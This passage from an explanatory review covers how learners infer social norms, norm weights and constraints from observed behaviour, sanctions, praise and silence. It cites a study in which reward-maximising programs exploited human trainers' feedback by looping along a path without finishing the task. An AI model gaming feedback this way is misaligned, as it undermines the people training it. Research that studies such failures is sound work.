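Several norms can hold at once, so exact inference requires a probability for every possible set of norms. Oldenburg and Tan's 68 candidate norms form 2⁶⁸ sets, or about 300 billion billion, and each would need its own planning. They instead use a mean-field approximation, which treats the posterior over sets as a product of separate probabilities, one for each norm. The learner updates each norm's probability by Bayes' rule as though that norm were the only one in force, so an observation requires 68 updates, each with its own plan. Cranefield and colleagues also score norms one at a time, for a similar reason.

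The approximation discards the relations between norms. Suppose agents keep passing up apples that are both on someone else's land and nearly the last in their patch. Either a ban on taking other people's apples or a ban on taking apples from sparse patches would explain this. Each ban has a prior probability of 0.05, and the observations are 10,000 times as probable if at least one ban holds as if neither does.

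| | Exact update | Separate updates |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the ban on other people's apples | 0.51 | 0.998 |
| Probability of the ban on sparse patches | 0.51 | 0.998 |
| Probability that both hold | 0.03 | 0.996 |

The exact learner is nearly certain that one ban holds but doesn't know which. If it later learned that the property ban was real, the probability of the other ban would fall back to 0.05, because the property ban would already explain the evidence. Statisticians call this explaining away. A learner that updates each norm separately can't do this, so it becomes almost certain of both bans. It still has a probability for every norm, but it has lost the most useful information in a full posterior, that the two bans are alternative explanations.

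### Watching the orchard

In Oldenburg and Tan's passive learning experiment, one learner spent 300 steps watching three experienced agents: a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian". The experienced agents were certain of the norms they practised, and nobody sanctioned anyone. The researchers varied the number of active norms and ran each condition 13 times. They counted a norm as learned once its probability reached 0.95. Recall is the share of active norms that were learned, and precision is the share of learned norms that were active.

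| Active norms | Precision after 75 steps | Recall after 75 steps | Precision after 300 steps | Recall after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

The recall is impressive, because the learner found most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error, without a model of the world, have needed millions of steps. The precision is poor, and it got worse with more observations. With five active norms, a recall of 0.83 and a precision of 0.32 mean that the learner ended up with roughly 13 norms, about nine of which nobody was practising. The same rough calculation gives between nine and twelve spurious norms in every row, so precision is higher with five active norms mainly because there were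 more real norms to find.

The learner had particular trouble with one of the five norms, which obliged the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. Its belief in this norm averaged only 0.4 at the end. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and Oldenburg and Tan think the learner often concluded that the obligation didn't exist when it was only hard to meet. A better likelihood would include the chance that an agent tries to comply and fails. A farmer chasing a cleaner would then count as evidence for the norm even if the farmer never delivered any apples. A belief of 0.4 still leaves the question open to further observation, whereas a learner that kept only its best guess would conclude that farmers owe nothing.

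Some of the spurious norms, such as the ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty, covered situations that never arose. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The ban probably gained support because the planner looks ahead. An agent that would have to stand still once the river got that dirty has an extra reason to keep it clean, so ordinary cleaning is slightly more probable under the ban than without it.

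Others came from overlapping rules, which the separate updates could not explain away. Some of these are harmless. A rule to clean the river whenever it is more than 30% dirty implies the same rule at 40% and at every higher threshold on the list. The ban on taking apples from other people's land likewise implies eight narrower bans among the 68 candidates. A learner that adopts an implied rule loses precision but acts no differently, so the precision of 0.32 probably makes the learner's conduct look worse than it was. Rules broader than the real one do more harm. A learner that believes it may never enter other people's land gives up moves that everyone else considers acceptable. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that future learners could first form beliefs about single norms and then combine them into a posterior over sets.

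### Shared constraints in robotics

Robotics researchers face much the same problem when they want a robot to learn constraints, the limits that human experts respect. The robot learns them from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of expert behaviour. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of recovering one constraint shared across several tasks.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, infer constraints from behaviour that would have earned more reward but that the expert avoided. With only one task, this kind of learner tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do. They therefore combine tasks with different rewards, which is like observing people with different wishes. For example, a person making toast and a person washing up go to different parts of the kitchen, but neither breaks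 the plates.

Varied demonstrations help to identify a constraint, but they seldom identify it fully. Kim and colleagues show that demonstrations identify a constraint if and only if there are as many distinct experts as combinations of state and action, and the constraint reduces each expert's reward. A grid of 36 cells with five possible moves would need 180 experts. They regard exact recovery as a "red herring" on realistic problems, and aim for a robot that is about as safe as the expert and earns at least as much reward.

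In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer shared constraints and personal tastes together. Some of their simulated experts like walking on grass and others like walking on rocks, but none may enter water. The algorithm receives 20 unlabelled paths, groups them by apparent taste, and looks for cells that, if forbidden, would make every group's paths more probable. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several harmless cells that nobody had visited, the same error as the imaginary ban on moving beside a dirty river.

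Shah and colleagues also used 50 sets of demonstrations to compare a learner that assumed two tastes with one that assumed a single taste. With two tastes, precision rose from 0.857 to 0.869 and recall from 0.935 to 0.955, which are small gains compared with the variation between runs. Both learners saw paths from both kinds of expert, so we can learn little from the comparison about the value of watching varied people. It suggests only that representing the variety explicitly helped the learner little in this small world.

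People also avoid situations that would lead to a violation later. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that methods like Kim and colleagues' recover both the forbidden states and the states from which an agent can no longer avoid entering them. In the cafeteria, a diner with a bus to catch might buy a sandwich and not take a tray, knowing there would be no time to return it. An observer could wrongly infer a norm against people in a hurry taking trays.

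Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn constraints without examples of forbidden behaviour. Their method learns the effects of actions from compliant demonstrations, then generates nearby alternatives that would have achieved higher reward. If a competent expert passed up a better alternative, a constraint probably ruled it out. In simulated robot control, this recovered constraints better than earlier methods that work from fixed data. The same idea would help a norm learner tell whether people avoid a place because of a norm or simply don't want to go there, provided it knows what people want.

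Most of this research assumes that experts never break the constraint. Shah and colleagues consider only cells that no expert entered as possible prohibitions, so a single trespass would rule out a real one. People break norms too often for this assumption to hold, so a norm learner needs a compliance rate or a finite penalty for violations.

### Norms or unusual tastes?

A critic could say that preferences explain all this behaviour just as well. Perhaps the diners who return their trays all dislike mess. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under certain technical conditions, an agent that obeys a constraint behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent whose reward is the original reward minus a suitable penalty. The violation cost in a norm-augmented Markov game is also a penalty subtracted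 from reward. So for one diner in one cafeteria, a norm with a violation cost of 5 and a dislike of mess of strength 5 predict the same behaviour, and no amount of data on that diner could separate them.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) accept that preference models can be stretched to fit norm-following, for instance by giving agents an "intrinsic reward" for it. They object that such models miss how people decide, which may involve asking what their role requires or what would happen if everybody acted the same way. That is a good reason to want a richer model, but an observer who sees only behaviour still can't tell norms from tastes unless the two predict different actions.

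| Situation | Expected under a norm | Expected under personal tastes |
|---|---|---|
| People with conflicting wishes face the same choice | Most of them act alike | They act differently |
| A member of the group visits another group | Their behaviour changes to fit the local rule | Their behaviour stays the same |
| A newcomer joins | They start out differently and come to act like the others | They keep to their own ways |
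| The group changes its rule | Many people change at about the same time | People change at different times, if at all |

A change in circumstances can also help distinguish a rule from a preference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the substitute reward may fail once the environment or the constraint changes, because the penalty was only the right size for the old conditions. If the cafeteria moves the rack further away, a diner with a mild dislike of mess may stop using it, while a diner who treats the rule as absolute will still walk to it. This test is weaker for ordinary norms, since people also stop following a norm of modest weight when compliance becomes too difficult.

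Seeing many people do the same thing can rule out a coincidence of separate tastes, but not a taste that the whole group shares. Suppose the traveller gives a probability of 0.3 to a norm, 0.6 to separate tastes and 0.1 to a local fondness for tidiness. Diners return their trays nine times in ten under the norm or the shared fondness, and three times in ten under separate tastes. After five returned trays, the probability of separate tastes is below 0.01, while the norm is at about 0.75 and the shared fondness at about 0.25. Further returned trays won't separate the norm from the shared fondness, because they are equally likely under both.

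Norms and shared tastes are also hard to separate because a norm can produce a shared taste. Tan and Ong asked 200 people about a diner who might return a tray and a pedestrian who might drop litter. Participants thought that people would be more likely to want the tray returned if a norm required it, and that the norm would affect behaviour even with desires held fixed. Tan and Ong then compared several models with these judgements. For littering, the model in which norms shape desires and both shape actions fitted best, with a correlation of 0.93, against 0.77 for desires alone and 0.46 for norms alone. The results for trays were less clear, as desires alone did as well as the combined model, at 0.94. If long-standing members have come to like what the norm requires, their behaviour can't show whether they are following the norm or their own tastes. Recent arrivals' behaviour is more informative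 because they formed their tastes elsewhere.

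## Learning norms from punishment, praise and silence

A newcomer who sees only how people behave often cannot tell a rule from a widespread preference. Seeing how others react to that behaviour can help, provided the newcomer has a reasonable idea of how often people in the group scold each other, and what for.

### How much a sanction or a silence is worth

Cranefield and colleagues build the likelihood of a sanction from three rates, which they assume are the same across the group:

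- *p*, the chance at each step that someone punishes the observed agent for reasons unrelated to any norm, such as malice
- *o*, the chance that someone notices a violation
- *s*, the chance that a person who notices a violation sanctions it

At each step of an observed journey, the learner checks whether the step breaks the candidate norm and whether a sanction follows at once.

| | Probability of a sanction | Probability of no sanction |
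|---|---|---|
| The step breaks the candidate norm | *p* + (1 − *p*) × *o* × *s* | (1 − *p*) × (1 − *o* × *s*) |
| The step does not break it | *p* | 1 − *p* |

If there are no norms, nothing counts as a violation, so the bottom row always applies. The likelihood ratio for a violation is therefore the top cell divided by the cell below it. For a step that complies with the candidate norm, the ratio is 1 whether or not anyone reacts.

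In their experiments, *p* is 0.01 and both *o* and *s* are 0.99, so the enforcement rate, *o* × *s*, is about 0.98. The probability that a violation is sanctioned is 0.98 if the norm exists and 0.01 if it doesn't, so observing a sanction multiplies the odds of the norm by about 98. The probability that a violation is ignored is 0.0197 if the norm exists and 0.99 if it doesn't, so observing an ignored violation divides the odds by about 50.

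Few human groups punish 98% of violations. The next table keeps *p* at 0.01 and lowers the enforcement rate.

| Enforcement rate | Factor for a sanctioned violation | Factor for an ignored violation | Ignored violations that offset one sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 21 | 0.8 | 14 |
| 2% | 3 | 0.98 | 54 |

The factor for silence is 1 minus the enforcement rate, so silence is weak evidence when enforcement is lax. A sanction can still be strong evidence in that case, as long as stray punishments are rarer than enforcement.

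A learner that confidently assumes the wrong enforcement rate can make a nearly irreversible error about whether a norm exists, and using a distribution over the rate can prevent this. Suppose ten diners abandon their trays and bystanders scold two of them. At an enforcement rate of 20%, these reactions multiply the odds of a tray norm by about 73. A learner that assumes a rate of 98% would divide the odds by about four billion, because eight violations went unpunished. A learner that gives each rate a probability of one half averages the two likelihoods and multiplies the odds by about 36. It also learns that, if there is a norm, people enforce it laxly.

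The noticing rate also varies with the occasion. If the traveller can see that the room was empty, *o* is zero for that violation, and they learn nothing from the silence.

The learner multiplies these factors by the evidence from the behaviour. In the earlier courtyard example, seeing someone cross the courtyard multiplies the odds of a norm against it by 0.1. If a bystander then tells them off, the combined factor is 0.1 × 98, or 9.8. Seeing nine people quietly take another route would support the norm about as much.

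Sanctions in this model are identical whatever the offence, so when a diner leaves a tray, crumbs and a chair in the aisle, a scolding multiplies the odds of all three corresponding norms by 98. Suppose the next diner leaves crumbs but no tray, and nobody objects. That silence nearly rules out the crumb norm if enforcement is strict, but it barely changes the norm's odds if the enforcement rate is 20%. In that case, the traveller must wait for more scoldings over different combinations of offences.

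Assuming that sanctions immediately follow violations also simplifies the inference. People often delay a reproach, however, and the learner would then wrongly attribute it to whatever the offender had just done. Cranefield and colleagues note that allowing for delays would require a likelihood that accounts for the possible matches between sanctions and earlier violations.

### Tests against two older methods

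Before this work, researchers tended to infer norms from either sanctions or ordinary behaviour. Savarimuthu and colleagues' method infers norms from the situations in which sanctions occur, so it needs people to break norms. Oren and Meneguzzi's older method, plan recognition, relies on people complying with norms in their ordinary behaviour.

Cranefield and colleagues compared both with their Bayesian learner on the graph of 35 places. Each learner observed 20 journeys, including the sanctions. They varied how often agents ignored the norms and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. The Bayesian learner adopted the 18 candidates with the highest odds. Each cell gives precision, then recall, after the twentieth journey.

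| Chance of ignoring the norms | Bayesian | Sanction mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65%, 96% | 45%, 5% | 0%, 0% |
| 30% | 67%, 85% | 5%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| 60% | 62%, 81% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 100% | 57%, 74% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

In the last row, agents ignore the norms when choosing their routes, so sanctions are the only evidence that norms exist. The Bayesian learner still recovers most of the compliant behaviour.

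Its precision is less impressive. When 1% of choices ignored the norms, precision rose only from 63% after one journey to 65% after twenty, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. About a third of the journeys such a learner made would still break a real norm.

The comparison also favours the Bayesian learner somewhat, because the real norms came from its own rule language, as Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge. They say both older methods failed because they adopted too many norms. This explanation fits plan recognition, which ended with 25 to 27 norms. But sanction mining ended with 8 to 17, fewer than the Bayesian learner, so it must have adopted the wrong ones.

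A separate experiment compared the Bayesian learner with and without sanctions, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. The results section reports that sanctions raised precision and lowered recall when 30% of choices ignored the norms, whereas the conclusion states that sanctions substantially improved recall. The results section is more believable because it describes the plotted data and offers a reason for the drop, which is that stray punishments may lead the learner to rule out permitted plans. The conclusion's claim may be left over from earlier experiments, since Cranefield and colleagues had already reported better recall in a 2015 abstract.

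The likelihood also makes a fall in recall plausible, because a sanction raises the odds of every candidate norm that the punished step would have broken, including false ones. A learner that adopts more of these candidates becomes stricter, so it breaks fewer real norms but also avoids more permitted behaviour.

### How people read a reproach

Tan and Ong ran their experiment with US participants recruited online, and the tray and litter stories each included a bystander. In the tray story, Casey sees Bailey leave a tray on the table and either asks Bailey to return it or keeps quiet. In the litter story, Darcy sees Avery drop crumpled paper in the street and either asks Avery to pick it up or keeps quiet.

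For each story, some participants judged how likely the norm was and what each character wanted. Others judged how likely each action would be, given various norms and desires. The researchers used these answers to set the models' probabilities. They then compared the models' results with what another group inferred from the characters' actions. This group had 49 people for the trays story and 51 for the litter story.

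Three models included both norms and desires but connected them differently, and two reduced models each left out either norms or desires. The table gives each model's correlation with the final group's judgements.

| Model | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms shape desires, and both shape actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires separately shape actions | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms shape actions only by shaping desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
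| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong prefer the first model, which has the highest average correlation over the two stories, 0.939. The next two average 0.931 and 0.905. They also conclude that accurate inference requires both norms and desires, but only the litter story supports this. In the tray story, desires alone did as well as the full model, and the two simpler causal models did even better. Each correlation seems to rest on only about eight average judgements, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

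The direction of the judgements is clearer. In both stories, participants judged the norm less likely after silence and more likely after a reproach. Many had been nearly certain of the norm before anyone acted, which left little room for evidence to raise their confidence. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the experiment in a setting so unfamiliar that participants have no idea what to expect.

### What a sanction reveals about the sanctioner

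Participants also inferred from a reproach that Casey wanted the tray returned. A sanction is a choice, so it is evidence about the person who imposes it as well as about the norm. Cranefield and colleagues account for private motives with a single rate of stray punishment for the whole group, but a learner that can recognise individuals can do better.

Suppose the traveller thinks that a tray norm exists with probability 0.5 and that one bystander in five is a busybody. These numbers are invented.

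| | Fair-minded bystander | Busybody |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scolding if the norm holds | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of scolding with no norm | 0.01 | 0.4 |

After one scolding, the probability of the norm rises to 0.83, and the probability that this bystander is a busybody rises from 0.2 to 0.35. If the same bystander scolds a second diner, the norm's probability rises only to 0.85, because a busybody would scold again whether or not the norm existed. If a different bystander scolds the second diner, it rises to 0.96. Treating two scoldings by the same person as independent would therefore overstate the evidence.

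If the traveller learns after the first scolding that the bystander is a busybody, the probability of the norm falls from 0.83 to 0.56. A traveller who had recorded only "there is a tray norm" could not discount the scolding in this way.

Cranefield and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a related extension in which the learner gives less weight to agents who often accuse trustworthy members and more weight to those who accuse untrustworthy ones.

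Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, built a fuller model of how people interpret an authority's decision to punish. An observer imagines the authority comparing its possible responses, such as a harsh punishment, a mild one or nothing. Each response *r* has a total value:

*U*(*r*) = α_target *U*_target(*r*) + *k*₁ α_justice *U*_justice(*r*) + *k*₂ α_self *U*_self(*r*)

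*U*_target is the harm to the person punished, and *U*_self is what the authority gains or loses. *U*_justice is highest when the harm is proportional to the wrongness of the act, and falls if the response is too lenient or too harsh. The α weights represent the authority's three motives, which are bias for or against the target, concern for justice, and selfishness. The *k*s are constants. The observer assumes the authority makes a noisily rational choice, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the wrongness and the three motives jointly.

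To test the model, Radkani and colleagues invented societies in which, for example, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and may confiscate all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". In the first study, 358 participants rated the act and the authority on seven-point scales before and after each possible response. When participants didn't know whether the act was wrong but believed the authority cared about justice, punishment made the act seem about 1.3 points more wrong than no punishment did. The difference was about 0.7 if they believed the authority cared little about justice, and only about 0.3 when the story had already described the act as common and harmless.

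In that last case, participants changed their view of the authority instead. Compared with not punishing, punishing a harmless act made the authority seem about 1.5 points less concerned with justice, while punishing a seriously harmful act made it seem about 2.2 points more concerned.

*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023), an earlier version of the study with 100 participants, found the same interdependence. Participants' view of the authority changed most when it did nothing about a very harmful act. So when observers are sure of a norm, silence may lower their opinion of whoever stayed silent without changing their belief in the norm. The paper also describes research on sanctions for sharing music files. Young adults who had never shared files judged the practice more unethical when the sanctions were harsher, while those who had shared them judged it less unethical.

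A second study by Radkani and colleagues, with 535 participants, varied the relationship between authority and target. People learned more about wrongness when an authority punished an ally, or let a competitor off, than when it did the reverse. A newcomer should likewise pay particular attention when friends scold each other, and expect little information from a friend's silence. (This effect was clear when participants knew nothing else about the authority, but only marginal when they already believed it was just.)

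The model's parameters were fitted to the first study, but it also predicted judgements in the next two, which used new participants and new circumstances. Its predictions correlated at 0.87 with changes in judged wrongness, compared with 0.70 for a regression that used only how much the punishment hurt. This is good evidence that people weigh norms and motives together. It's weaker evidence about ordinary norm learning, because all the participants were US adults reading about imaginary authorities, and most of the sanctions a newcomer sees come from peers. Radkani and colleagues leave the difference between peers and authorities to future work.

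Joint inference can also lead careful observers to different conclusions from the same events. In a fourth study, everyone saw an authority harshly punish daxing four days in a row. In one society, some people already believed daxing was wrong and others only trusted the authority, and the two groups' average judgements of wrongness ended within 0.05 points of each other. In another society, half began by believing daxing was wrong and half by believing it was harmless. These groups ended 2 points apart about daxing and 1.7 points apart about the authority's concern for justice, which both had been uncertain about at the start. More punishment of the same kind is therefore a poor way to settle such a disagreement, and independent evidence about the act or the authority would be more useful.

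### Punishment and reward as messages

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) shows why a learner that skips this inference and just does whatever earns praise and avoids reproach tends to fail when the feedback comes from people. Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for every step along the path to the house. A dog that reads each biscuit as "that was right" will learn to go indoors, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible will pace back and forth on the path and never go in.

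In the first experiment, 39 participants gave feedback on single moves by 24 virtual dogs, on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). The dogs were supposed to follow the path and stay out of the garden. Thirty-six participants gave feedback that a dog maximising its total reward could exploit. One six-step loop through the garden, which never reached the house, earned an average total of 1.2.

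The effect was weaker when people trained one dog that improved over time. Participants gradually reduced their rewards for correct steps, and after seven perfect days the same loop earned 0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. When 180 people trained actual learning programs, they could teach the full task to programs that treated feedback as a signal of the correct action. But programs that maximised reward learned to stay on the path and kept collecting rewards there without entering the house, and the trainers did not reduce these rewards to stop them. Results were similar when the learners appeared on screen as children.

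The successful programs used Bayes' rule to infer how the trainer wanted them to behave, much as a norm learner infers a norm from a scolding. This improves on reward maximisation because the learner can apply what it infers to cases where nobody is there to react.

If punishment works as a message, it need not cause harm. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* (2021) found that people expect harmless but communicative punishments to work as well as harmful ones, and sometimes prefer them. People also expect a punishment to teach more when its meaning is easier to infer. A norm learner that counted only harmful sanctions would therefore miss many relevant ones. A diner may learn more from someone's glance at the abandoned tray than from an unexplained fine. Four experiments in *Crime Because Punishment*, with 890 participants in total, suggest that people also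 take punishment as a sign that an act is harmful, so a newcomer could infer both the rule and a reason for it.

### Praise, and feedback that never comes

Cranefield and colleagues model only negative sanctions. Modelling praise takes more than reversing the sign, because people often praise what they don't require. Thanking someone for returning their tray would be odd in a cafeteria where everyone must do it, but is more likely where it is an optional kindness. The following probabilities are invented.

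| Hypothesis | Someone praises a returned tray | Someone scolds over an abandoned tray |
|---|---|---|
| Returning trays is required | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Returning trays is welcome but optional | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Nobody minds either way | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Praise is ten times as probable if returning trays is optional but kind as if it is required, and four times as probable if it is required as if people are indifferent. If the three hypotheses start out equally probable, then after one instance of praise and one scolding, the probability is about 0.67 that returning trays is required and about 0.32 that it is an optional kindness. A learner that sorted feedback only into approval and disapproval would count the praise as further evidence that returning trays is required.

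Praise can also mean merely that something is allowed. Ho and colleagues grouped their first 39 participants by how they gave feedback. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house. A biscuit from the second group meant only that the dog was somewhere it was allowed to be. Ho and colleagues cite Loftin and colleagues (2014), who also found that people follow different strategies when they train software with rewards and punishments.

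These habits matter even more for interpreting silence. Suppose a new kitchen worker could have either of two supervisors. The first praises 70% of correct actions and scolds 10% of mistakes, and the second praises 10% of correct actions and scolds 70% of mistakes. Otherwise, both stay silent. The first supervisor is three times as likely to be silent after a mistake as after a correct action, while the second is three times as likely to be silent after a correct action as after a mistake.

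If the worker thinks the two kinds of supervisor are equally likely, the first silence is no evidence of whether they acted correctly. But if they already know that one of their actions was correct and it drew no comment, the probability that they have the second kind rises to 0.75. The next silence, after an action they are unsure of, then favours "correct" by about 1.7 to 1. A worker who assumed from the start that silence meant approval would have been right with one kind of supervisor and wrong with the other. A worker who treats the supervisor's habits as another unknown can learn what silence means while learning the rules of the kitchen.

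People may also keep quiet because of how a reprimand would make them look. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (2022) treats the decision to punish as based partly on what onlookers will conclude about the punisher's motives. A diner who fears seeming petty may say nothing about an abandoned tray, even if everyone agrees that people should return their trays. The chance of a sanction therefore depends on who is watching as well as on whether anyone noticed the violation. A newcomer who assumed the same enforcement rate for a crowded lunch and a quiet afternoon would misread the silence in at least one of them.

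## Estimating how much each norm counts

An observer can learn how much a norm counts only when following it requires giving something up or breaking another norm. A diner who passes the tray rack on the way out will probably leave their tray there whether the norm of returning trays matters a lot or hardly at all. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) describes an employee, Andy, who must not disclose confidential work information to other companies but must share information about a joint project with one of them. If some of the project information is confidential, Andy has to break one of the norms, and his choice is evidence of which counts more.

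Oldenburg and Tan's learners infer which norms exist, but the researchers set the cost of a violation in advance, and it is the same for every prohibition. A learner could therefore never discover that the group minds trespassing more than stripping a sparse patch. In their theory, sufficiently high violation costs guarantee that a set of norms is stable once agents believe in it strongly enough. Oldenburg and Tan suspect that the same costs helped useless norms survive in their simulations.

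### Inferring a weight from choices

To infer weights, a learner can start with the same kind of formula and treat the costs as unknown. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of norm *j*, and let *v*ⱼ(*a*) be 1 if action *a* breaks that norm and 0 if it doesn't. The value of an action is its ordinary reward minus the weights of the norms it breaks:

*U*(*a*) = *R*(*a*) − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *v*ⱼ(*a*)

Under noisily rational choice, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β*U*(*a*)). The number β measures the actor's consistency. At zero the actor chooses at random, and at high values the actor nearly always takes the best option. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the weights:

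P(*w* | choices) ∝ P(*w*) × P(choice 1 | *w*) × P(choice 2 | *w*) × …

With one norm and two options, what matters is the temptation, *t*, which is how much the actor would gain by breaking the norm if the norm didn't count:

P(comply | *w*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*w* − *t*)))

Suppose the traveller already knows that the cafeteria has a tray norm, and thinks its weight is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Leaving a tray on the table saves a walk, and avoiding the walk is worth 2. If β is 1, a diner returns the tray with probability 0.27 if the weight is 1 and 0.73 if it is 3. Each returned tray multiplies the odds of the heavier weight by 0.73/0.27, or 2.7, and each abandoned tray divides them by the same factor. After two returned trays and one abandoned one, the probability of the heavier weight is 73%, and the posterior mean is 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × 1 = 2.46.

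A traveller who kept only the most probable weight would record 3, and one who kept only the mean would record 2.46, a weight that neither hypothesis allows. Neither traveller could tell from the recorded number that one more abandoned tray would make the two hypotheses equally probable again.

The same two hypotheses show how much the size of the temptation matters. In the last column, the traveller sees one diner and guesses the weight that diner's choice favours.

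| Temptation | Chance of compliance, weight 1 | Chance of compliance, weight 3 | Factor for compliance | Factor for a violation | Chance of guessing the right weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (breaking the norm is a nuisance) | 0.98 | 0.998 | 1.02 | 0.14 | 51% |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 0.18 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 0.37 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 6.6 | 0.90 | 55% |

When breaking the norm is a nuisance anyway, nearly everyone complies, so the traveller learns almost nothing. When the temptation is 5, a returned tray would be strong evidence for the heavier weight, but few diners would return one under either hypothesis. The traveller learns most when the temptation is close to the weights they are trying to tell apart.

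Making a behaviour more burdensome should therefore separate behaviours that carry weight from those that don't. Wynn and colleagues tried this with language-model agents that had been copying both a community's enforced norm and its harmless quirks. They made the quirks burdensome. A competent agent should then have dropped the quirks and kept the norm, but across nearly all the models and designs, the agents largely abandoned both. For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model tested, task performance and compliance with the norm each fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation.

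### When norms conflict

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) addresses the forward problem, in which an agent knows the weights and must decide what to do. It represents norms as statements in temporal logic that the agent tries to make true. If the agent can't satisfy all of them, it minimizes the total violation, weighted by importance. The method produced reasonable behaviour in four scenarios with a simulated vacuum cleaner, including when actions turned out badly by chance.

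An observer can run such a model backwards and ask which weights would make the observed choices likely. Suppose a diner is about to be late for a meeting, and returning the tray would make them late. If both norms apply and nothing else is at stake, the formula above gives

P(be punctual) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*w*_punctual − *w*_tray)))

If diners in this position leave their trays 73% of the time and β is 1, punctuality weighs 1 more than returning trays. Such conflicts reveal only the difference between the weights, so however many the observer sees, they can't distinguish weights of 2 and 1 from weights of 20 and 19. To estimate the weights themselves, the observer needs at least one case in which a norm competes with something of known value. For example, if the observer has already used ordinary temptations to estimate the tray norm's weight at 3, then punctuality's weight is 4.

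A learner should also keep the two weights in one joint posterior. While the traveller is unsure of the tray norm's weight, they are equally unsure of punctuality's weight, and learning one will determine the other. Two separate ranges of probable values would lose that connection.

### A heavy norm or a consistent actor?

The examples so far assume that the observer knows β, but a newcomer seldom does. Suppose 73% of diners return their trays when the temptation is 2. This tells the observer only that β(*w* − 2) = 1, and very different pairs of consistency β and weight *w* satisfy that equation.

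| Consistency, β | Weight | Compliance when the temptation is 2 | Compliance when the temptation is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 73% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 73% | 5% |

Watching some diners who face a temptation of 4 would help to distinguish the four pairs, which predict different compliance rates there, whereas watching a thousand more at the same temptation as before would not. The weight is the temptation at which people comply half the time, and β is how sharply compliance falls around that point. If the learner keeps only one pair after seeing the first temptation, its prediction of compliance at the next may be badly wrong. A posterior over both the weight and β would give a suitably wide range of predictions.

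This solution requires a known scale for the temptations, but the traveller may know that one walk is twice as long as another without knowing how much diners mind walking. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) analyses this problem in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. The players are noisily rational, and their choice probabilities depend only on payoffs divided by a temperature, which is the inverse of consistency. Doubling every payoff and the temperature leaves behaviour unchanged, so an observer can't tell a consistent player in a low-stakes game from an erratic player in a high-stakes game.

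One estimator fixes the overall size of the payoff weights by convention. It first counts how often each player chooses each action, then fits the ratio of the weights to the temperature by least squares, and finally uses the convention to separate the two. The answer is unique if and only if the players' choices are not uniformly random and the features of the game vary enough to distinguish the weights. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

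The convention can be wrong without doing much harm. In a simulated game with 20 actions per player and eight features, Virk and colleagues assumed overall sizes between a tenth and ten times the true value. The estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor, but the relative importance of the features stayed accurate. A norm learner can therefore infer that diners care 1.5 times as much about the tray norm as about saving a walk, which is enough to predict most of their choices. It can't tell from behaviour alone whether one diner cares more in absolute terms than another, because a diner who cares twice as much about everything but chooses half as consistently would behave the same way.

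Some uncertainty remains even when the learner knows β. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that noisily rational behaviour determines rewards only up to two kinds of change. One, called potential shaping, adds a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back when the agent leaves. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. So a diner who feels guilty on leaving the table may behave exactly like one who feels guilty only at the exit. This ambiguity is mostly harmless while circumstances stay the same, but it could mislead a learner about which step broke the norm.

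### Soft constraints from demonstrations

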